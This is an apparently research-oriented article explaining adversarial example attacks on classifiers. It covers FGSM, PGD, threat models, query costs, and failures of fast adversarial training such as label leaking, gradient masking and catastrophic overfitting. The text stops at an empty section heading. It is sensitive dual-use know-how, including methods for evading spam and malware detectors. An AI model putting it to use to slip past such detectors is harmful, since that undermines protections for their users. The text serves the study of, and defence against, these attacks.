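# Adversarial perturbations against classifiers: white-box and black-box attacks and what they cost

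## What an adversarial perturbation is and how attacks are classified

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, someone changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for people to notice, and a network that had labelled it correctly now labels it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such images for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems are subject to the same kind of attack because somebody gains from a wrong label.

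Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely makes a classifier err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case". Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits support this description. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small neural networks, while chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made both networks misclassify every digit in the training set.

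### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a 32×32 image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 image has 150,528. The length of the list is the input dimension, d. The classifier f assigns one of k labels to each input x. A neural network computes a score for each label, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score.

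The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output for x fits the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The cross-entropy is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d slopes, one for each coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Training differentiates the same loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to lower it, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change x so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, computes all d slopes in a single backward pass, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to classify the input once.

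### The two standard problems

Attackers pose their task in one of two ways. With a fixed perturbation budget ε, they look for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) bases its robust training method on this problem. An inner step raises the loss within a set of allowed perturbations, and an outer step adjusts the model to lower it.

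The other formulation fixes the outcome and minimises the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

For a perfect attacker, the two problems would give the same information. The solution of the second problem, ρ(x), is the size of the smallest change that flips the label of x, so a budget of ε is enough for x exactly when ε is at least ρ(x). The attack success rate at that budget (the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors) is therefore the share of those inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε. Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

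Real attackers fall short of this, partly because the loss is only a proxy for the error. Under cross-entropy, a loss above ln k guarantees a wrong label and a loss below ln 2 guarantees the right one. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can go with either. A neural network's loss can also have several local maxima, so an attack that follows the gradient can get stuck at one that isn't the highest. A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured success rates are lower bounds on what the best possible attack would achieve, and the smallest perturbations found are upper bounds on the smallest that would work.

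Both problems come in an untargeted and a targeted version, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*. The untargeted attacker accepts any label other than the true label y, and raises the loss for y. The targeted attacker wants one chosen label, y*, and lowers the loss for that label instead. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the smallest targeted change is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. On a task with 1,000 classes, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted attacker and only one satisfies the targeted attacker. The two goals coincide on a two-class task such as spam filtering. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls the two versions "error-generic" and "error-specific".

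### Measuring the change: ℓ∞ and ℓ2

A budget must specify the norm used to measure the perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget therefore limits the combined size of the changes, and the attacker can make large changes to a few coordinates or tiny changes to all of them.

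If every one of d coordinates moves by the full ε, the squares add up to dε², so the ℓ2 length is ε√d, and no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can be longer. A common budget for images is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale in which files store pixel values. On a 32×32 colour image this allows an ℓ2 length of at most

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74

and on a 224×224 image

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2

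The second limit is seven times the first because the image's sides are seven times as long. If an attacker keeps the ℓ2 budget at 1.74 and spreads it evenly over the larger image, each value can change by only about 1/255 of its range. The attacker could instead change just three values from minimum to maximum. An ε reported for small images therefore can't be applied directly to large ones, and converting an ℓ∞ figure into an ℓ2 figure requires d. Szegedy and colleagues avoided part of this problem by dividing the ℓ2 length by √d, which gives a typical change per pixel. They reported 0.058 for one network that classifies digits in 784-pixel images, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

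Norms are also only a rough proxy for whether a person still sees the original content, which is what matters to the attacker. A small norm guarantees very little in text, where a change swaps whole words or characters, or in malware, where the altered program still has to run.

### Origins in spam and malware filtering

Research on evasion started with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. They called this set the "minimum cost camouflage". Finding it is the smallest-perturbation problem, with size measured by these penalties instead of a norm. They showed that the exact problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all large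 cases quickly) even for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from separate features, though dynamic programming can approximate the answer to any precision.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know everything about a filter, so they assumed the spammer sees only its verdicts. Their algorithm for linear classifiers with continuous features starts from one blocked message and one accepted message. It changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the verdict flips, which identifies a feature that affects the verdict. A binary search along that feature then brings the message close to the decision boundary. From there, the algorithm changes each other feature until the verdict flips again and calculates the feature's weight from the size of the change. The spammer then alters only the feature with the most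 weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this evades the filter at a cost within any chosen factor above 1 of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of queries was thus already an established measure of an attack before anyone attacked deep networks.

Those results covered linear classifiers. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade non-linear ones, including support vector machines and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. Their attacker minimises the detector's score for "malicious" while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. This is the budget problem. They preferred it because a defender can catch a sample that barely crosses the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold,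 so the attacker should go as far past the boundary as the budget permits. Following the gradient can also lead into regions where the detector had no training data and its score is unreliable, so they added a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate files. They considered one attacker with perfect knowledge and another who knows only the type of classifier and its features. The second attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model and attacks that.

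Szegedy and colleagues applied the smallest-perturbation form to deep image classifiers. They chose a wrong label and searched for the shortest ℓ2 change that would produce it. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the change's length and the loss, and searched over the weight. For every network and sample they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

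### Goal, capability and knowledge

Results obtained under such different assumptions are hard to compare unless each attack comes with a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines this as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a claim to robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by the same three criteria in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and adds a fourth, the stage of learning at which the attack takes place.

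Attacks can be classified by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples to violate integrity at deployment time. The model has finished training, and the attacker alters its inputs so that its predictions serve the attacker's purpose. Poisoning can also violate integrity, but it interferes with training. Evasion requires control over test inputs, and the perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change them. Black-box evasion generally also requires query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and read predictions.

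The NIST taxonomy divides attackers into three grades by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. Taken literally, these definitions make an attacker who has the complete trained model but not its training data a gray-box attacker. But that attacker doesn't need the training data to compute gradients, and when the taxonomy discusses evasion, Vassilev and colleagues describe the white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters. This narrower definition is the useful one for adversarial perturbations, where white-box access means being able to compute the model's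 gradients. They justify assuming this much access because it tests a system against the worst case.

Black-box access is further divided by what the target model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees class probabilities or other confidence scores and can use queries to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker computes directly. In a label-only attack, which the NIST taxonomy calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. An attacker who cannot query the target at all must rely on transfer, computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it also fools the target. Some papers, including *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), treat this last case as a separate category called "no-box".

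This division still lumps together attackers with very different resources. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorted 164 attacks along four finer axes:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target interactively before submitting the final input.
- **Feedback:** the label alone, the scores of the top k classes, or the scores of all classes.
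- **Quality of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training distribution not at all, partly or completely.
- **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether there is enough to train a useful model.

The scheme treats access to a publicly available pretrained model as a sub-axis, since such a model gives the attacker the benefit of data that somebody else collected. The scheme forms a grid of 24 cells, and the reviewers found no attacks for 12 of them. The empty cells include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly matches the target's data or doesn't match it at all, which the reviewers consider perhaps the most realistic situation. Only one surveyed attack was designed for top-k scores, although commercial services commonly return them.

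The finer axes affect how published comparisons should be read. Suya and colleagues found that in targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that read full scores succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Auxiliary resources can matter as much. In another experiment, an attack that read full scores needed 2,317 queries on average. The average fell to 117 when the same attack first tried perturbations computed on four substitute models and queried only for the images on which those had failed. Both versions succeeded every time. A paper can't credit such a saving to a better search method if its attacker simply started with more resources, because the comparison is then between threat models.

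### Units of cost

Researchers often measure three resources that an attack uses. The first is computation, which they usually count in gradient evaluations. A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through a model for one input. This count is convenient but imperfect, because some attacks do more work per step. Suya and colleagues compared two variants of an iterative gradient attack. One did slightly better after equal numbers of steps, but the other ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

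The second quantity is the number of queries to the target, where one query means sending one input and reading the answer. The third is perturbation size in a stated norm, which applies to every attack because a larger change is easier to find but also easier to notice. An attacker can often reduce one of these quantities by increasing another. Label-only methods, for example, start with a large change and use more queries to shrink it. Whether people who attack deployed systems behave like any of these models is a separate question. The table below gives the units for each level of access, with perturbation size in every row.

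| Access level | What the attacker sees | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights, and therefore exact gradients for any input | Gradient evaluations on the target |
| Gray-box | Part of the system, such as the architecture without the weights | Gradient evaluations on a substitute, plus any queries |
| Black-box, scores | Probabilities or scores for all classes or the top k | Queries |
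| Black-box, labels only | The predicted class | Queries |
| Black-box, no queries (transfer) | Nothing from the target before the final input | Gradient evaluations on a substitute, plus the cost of obtaining it |

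## Attacks that take one gradient step

The cheapest white-box attack computes one gradient and changes the input once. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every coordinate with a non-zero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range.

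### Deriving the step

The formula solves the budget problem for a simplified loss. Near x, a smooth loss is close to its first-order expansion

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where g is the gradient at x. The attacker can't change L(x, y), so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the best choice is to move every one by the full ε in the direction of its slope, which gives δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Steep and shallow slopes get the same change. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, or ε‖g‖₁.

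Under an ℓ2 budget the coordinates share one allowance, so it pays to give more of it to the steep slopes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum can't exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore the gradient rescaled to length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is now ε‖g‖₂. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares this normalised-gradient step with other one-step methods.

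Either version needs only one gradient evaluation per input, whereas the earlier L-BFGS search solved an optimisation problem for every image. Checking whether the label has changed takes one more forward pass. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends FGSM for tasks that need many adversarial examples.

A one-step attack relies on the first-order expansion of the loss being accurate across the whole allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is certain to find the perturbation that increases the loss most if the gradient is constant throughout that region. If the gradient changes direction there, the step can miss nearby perturbations that increase the loss much more.

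### A linear example

A linear classifier has a constant gradient, so the arithmetic is exact. Take the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and the input (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and let the classifier answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The score is

2(1) − 1(0.5) + 3(0.2) − 2(0.9) = 0.3

An attacker with ε = 0.05 moves each coordinate against its weight. The first and third go down and the other two go up, which gives (0.95, 0.55, 0.15, 0.95) and a new score of

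2(0.95) − 1(0.55) + 3(0.15) − 2(0.95) = −0.1

The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, and the label flips. A budget of 0.3/8 = 0.0375 would have been enough to reach the boundary. Of the 16 ways to move the four coordinates up or down by 0.05, only this one takes the score below zero. With thousands of coordinates, much smaller changes to each can add up to the same effect.

The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would move the coordinates by about 0.047, 0.024, 0.071 and 0.047, in proportion to the weights. That lowers the score by 0.42, slightly more than the first perturbation does, but it moves the third coordinate further than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

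The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. Its loss is curved, but the loss depends on the input only through the score, so the step that moves the score furthest toward the wrong class also raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

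### The first error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the step to work. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with ε = 0.1.

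These figures are mainly of historical interest because the networks had no defence and the budgets are hard to compare with later ones. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and remain readable. On CIFAR-10, they preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 isn't a tenth of the pixel range. In their best-known example, a far smaller budget of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

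A bigger budget doesn't help a single step much. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kurakin and colleagues measured FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. A bigger budget can even weaken the attack. When they used a targeted step against an undefended network, accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. A perfect attacker would never do worse with more budget, since it could leave the excess unused. But FGSM always moves the full distance in a direction computed at the starting point, and that direction becomes less reliable the further it goes.

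### Targeted steps and random starts

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label y*, so the sign in front of the step changes:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y*))

Kurakin and colleagues set y* to either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for that image. Neither choice requires the attacker to know the true label.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, added a random start. The attacker first moves every coordinate by α in a random direction, with α smaller than ε, and then computes the gradient at the new point x′ and spends the rest of the budget:

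x′ = x + α · (random signs), x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The total change to any coordinate is still at most ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that the random start made the attack stronger, even though it uses half of the allowed change when α = ε/2. On an undefended Inception v3, a Google image classifier, the least-likely-class step at ε = 16/256 caused errors on 69.6% of ImageNet test images without the random start and 80.0% with it. They took this as a sign that the loss is less smooth right next to the data than a little further away.

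### Label leaking

Because the step takes so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it for adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples recomputed for its current weights. They gave the clean and altered images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, the maxout network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later attempts to repeat this on larger problems produced three kinds of failure, and in each the model looked robust when it wasn't.

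Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM images, and the resulting model was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε. They called this failure label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the image so regularly that the model can learn to infer the label from the change.

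The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, which doesn't use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on altered ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The researchers therefore advised against testing robustness with any one-step method that uses the true label, and suggested using the model's predicted label instead. But training with predicted labels worked poorly. In a shorter run, it gave 43.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 2, barely above the 40.7% of a model with no adversarial training. Training with random target classes gave 73.0%.

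Their explanation of label leaking may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack doesn't use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start before the step helped models avoid label leaking.

### Gradient masking

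A model can also pass a one-step test because of gradient masking, which means its gradient no longer points towards the adversarial examples that still exist within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues explained why training on one-step examples encourages this. Such training rewards low loss at the point where the single step lands. It doesn't distinguish between a model with low loss everywhere within the budget, which is robust, and a model whose loss curves around each image so that the step lands somewhere harmless.

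They then examined an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class steps. On an ordinary Inception v3, the loss after one step averaged 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack could find, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained model's gradient pointed in unhelpful directions, even though it was longer on average (0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary model).

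The error rates of different attacks on the two models show how misleading the one-step test was. All of them use ε = 16/256.

| Attack | Gradients used | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained model, a random step followed by a gradient step did better than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the model's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred to the trained model caused a 36.3% error rate, compared with 26.6% for the attack that used the model's own gradient. An attacker with full access could also use the transferred perturbations, so a white-box attack that does worse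 than a transferred one is a warning sign that the white-box result understates the model's vulnerability.

The adversarially trained model had learned to generate poor attacks, which goes further than memorising the particular examples it trained on. Perturbations computed on it were weak against other models too. They caused a 36.4% error rate on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 42% to 44% for perturbations from two other undefended networks.

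As a remedy, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes some of the training examples from other, fixed models, so the model being trained can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own loss. The model's highest error rate under a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The loss reached by a one-step attack rose from 7% to between 13% and 18% of the maximum found by an iterative attack. White-box attacks with a random start or several steps still succeeded about as often as before.

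### Catastrophic overfitting

The third failure happens suddenly, in the middle of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) set out to show in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training could match training with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that repeats a smaller step and keeps the perturbation within the budget. One-step training needs two backward passes per update, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. PGD training needs one backward pass for each step of the attack, plus one for the weights. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying only the step's starting point and size, and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack.

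| Starting point of the step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

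Training took about 12 minutes in each case. PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD in 69 minutes. In the two failed runs, that accuracy had abruptly dropped to zero, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the plain FGSM run before the collapse kept it at 38.86%. They suspected that the failed runs had trained the network only on perturbations with each coordinate at plus or minus ε, and never on values in between.

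Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing PGD training to use only such extreme perturbations. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety didn't matter. They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. After clipping, a random start with a step of 10/255 produces about the same ℓ2 length as a plain step of 7/255. Training with the plain 7/255 step gave 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Their account also fits the failure at 16/255, because a step that long pushes every coordinate to its limit regardless of the starting point.

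A shorter step only postpones the problem. With the recommended random start, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 10/255. To study the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In one plain FGSM run, at around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch (one pass through the training data), and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, another case of gradient masking, so anyone who monitored only the training attack would have seen an improvement.

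The same collapse occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify individual filters responsible for the collapse, so they added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. The penalty, GradAlign, prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. The ImageNet results didn't fit this pattern. Plain FGSM training was stable at 2/255 and 4/255, and at 6/255 the version with the random start collapsed while the plain version didn't. They hadn't repeated the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this difference may have been due to chance.

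### Remedies and explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many remedies that need less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups much of this work into methods that add randomness, add a penalty to the loss, or adapt the step size during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm of the attack instead of adding noise. Published results were hard to compare because the networks, schedules and training data differed. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore trained classifiers with more than twenty methods under one protocol. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

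| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping) | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 |

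Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. But they apply weight averaging to the one-step methods, so the fairer comparison is with PGD that also uses weight averaging, which remains slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. They also keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% instead of zero. The success of N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that short perturbations are the key, since adding more noise without clipping should make them longer.

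Explanations of the collapse still differ. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of them appear before the collapse, and the proposed fix penalises them. The fix looks unreliable on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a noise-based variant averaged 8.7% in the benchmark with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs. That spread suggests that some runs collapsed. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. In this explanation, the network learns to rely on the pattern the attack adds, much as in label leaking, and the fix is to steer it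 back to the image's content.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. Pan saved the weights of a plain FGSM training run, and their running average, every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under the same attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy disappeared. If the loss barely changes in that direction, training does almost nothing to correct the drift. Finer checkpoints showed the FGSM and PGD directions separating over the last 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is too short a warning for anyone who checks once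 per epoch.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this reset to a training method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, level with averaged PGD training. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, however, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts along with the weights. It also requires the validation score to drop when training collapses, and in one failed run that score stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

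## Attacks that take many gradient steps

FGSM computes one gradient and uses it to take a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. An iterative attack takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. Each step requires another gradient evaluation, but the attacker usually reaches a higher loss within the same budget and can also search for the smallest change that flips the label.

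### The basic iterative method

The simplest version repeats the FGSM step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called it the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the attacker clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε, with a few extra steps in case it changes direction along the way.

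They compared this method with FGSM on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using an ordinary Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest budget they tried, and again gained little from larger budgets up to 32. The iterative method produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that. The network's error rate under FGSM kept rising up to ε = 128, but changes that large also make the image unrecognisable to people, so they aren't adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. A targeted version of the iterative method, aimed at the least likely class, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

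### Projected gradient descent

Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this update as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for large optimisation problems with constraints:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each coordinate of the perturbation at ±ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, it means shrinking any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, as Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the manual of a widely available attack library. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ2 length of 0.5. With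 ε = 0.25, the ℓ2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2), while the ℓ∞ projection clips it to (0.25, 0.25), which changes its direction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget also uses the normalised-gradient step instead of the sign step.

The basic iterative method starts at the original image. Madry and colleagues started at a random point within the budget, and often ran the attack several times from different points. An input counts as broken if any restart succeeds, so more restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy.

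Attackers usually fix the number of steps in advance, but they can stop as soon as the label changes, or continue to make the model more confident in its wrong answer. A step can lower the loss, so the last point isn't necessarily the best. A careful implementation stores the best point found so far, but many return only the last, according to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks.

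### An example in which one step fails

A made-up loss with two coordinates shows what the extra steps do. Let

L = 0.2a + 0.1b − ab

and let the attacker start at (0, 0) with ε = 1, so that a and b can each range from −1 to 1. The label flips when L exceeds 0.5. The slope in a is 0.2 − b and the slope in b is 0.1 − a. At the start both are positive, so FGSM increases both coordinates by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The loss there is −0.7, lower than where it started, because the term −ab has outgrown the other two.

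Sign steps of 0.15 begin in the same direction but soon turn.

| Step | Point (a, b) | Slopes at that point | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.20, 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.15, 0.15) | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0) | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.06 |
| 4 | (0.60, −0.30) | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | (0.75, −0.45) | 0.65, −0.65 | 0.44 |
| 6 | (0.90, −0.60) | 0.80, −0.80 | 0.66 |
| 9 | (1, −1) | 1.20, −0.90 | 1.10 |

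After the first step, the slope in b is negative, so the attacker increases a and decreases b from then on. The loss passes 0.5 at the sixth step. By the ninth, the projection holds the point at the corner (1, −1), where L = 1.1 is the highest value in the square.

The attack fails with a step size of 0.25. The first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where both slopes are negative, so the second step returns to (0, 0). The attack then alternates between these two points however many steps it takes, and L never rises above 0.0125. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the model was robust at this input.

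A random start usually avoids the loop. Even with steps of 0.25, about 88% of the starting points in the square lead to (1, −1) or to the opposite corner, (−1, 1), which is also a local maximum, with L = 0.9, and also flips the label. Halving the step to 0.125 works too. From (0.25, 0.25), the attack then moves to (0.125, 0.125), where the slopes have opposite signs, and L starts to climb.

### What extra steps gain

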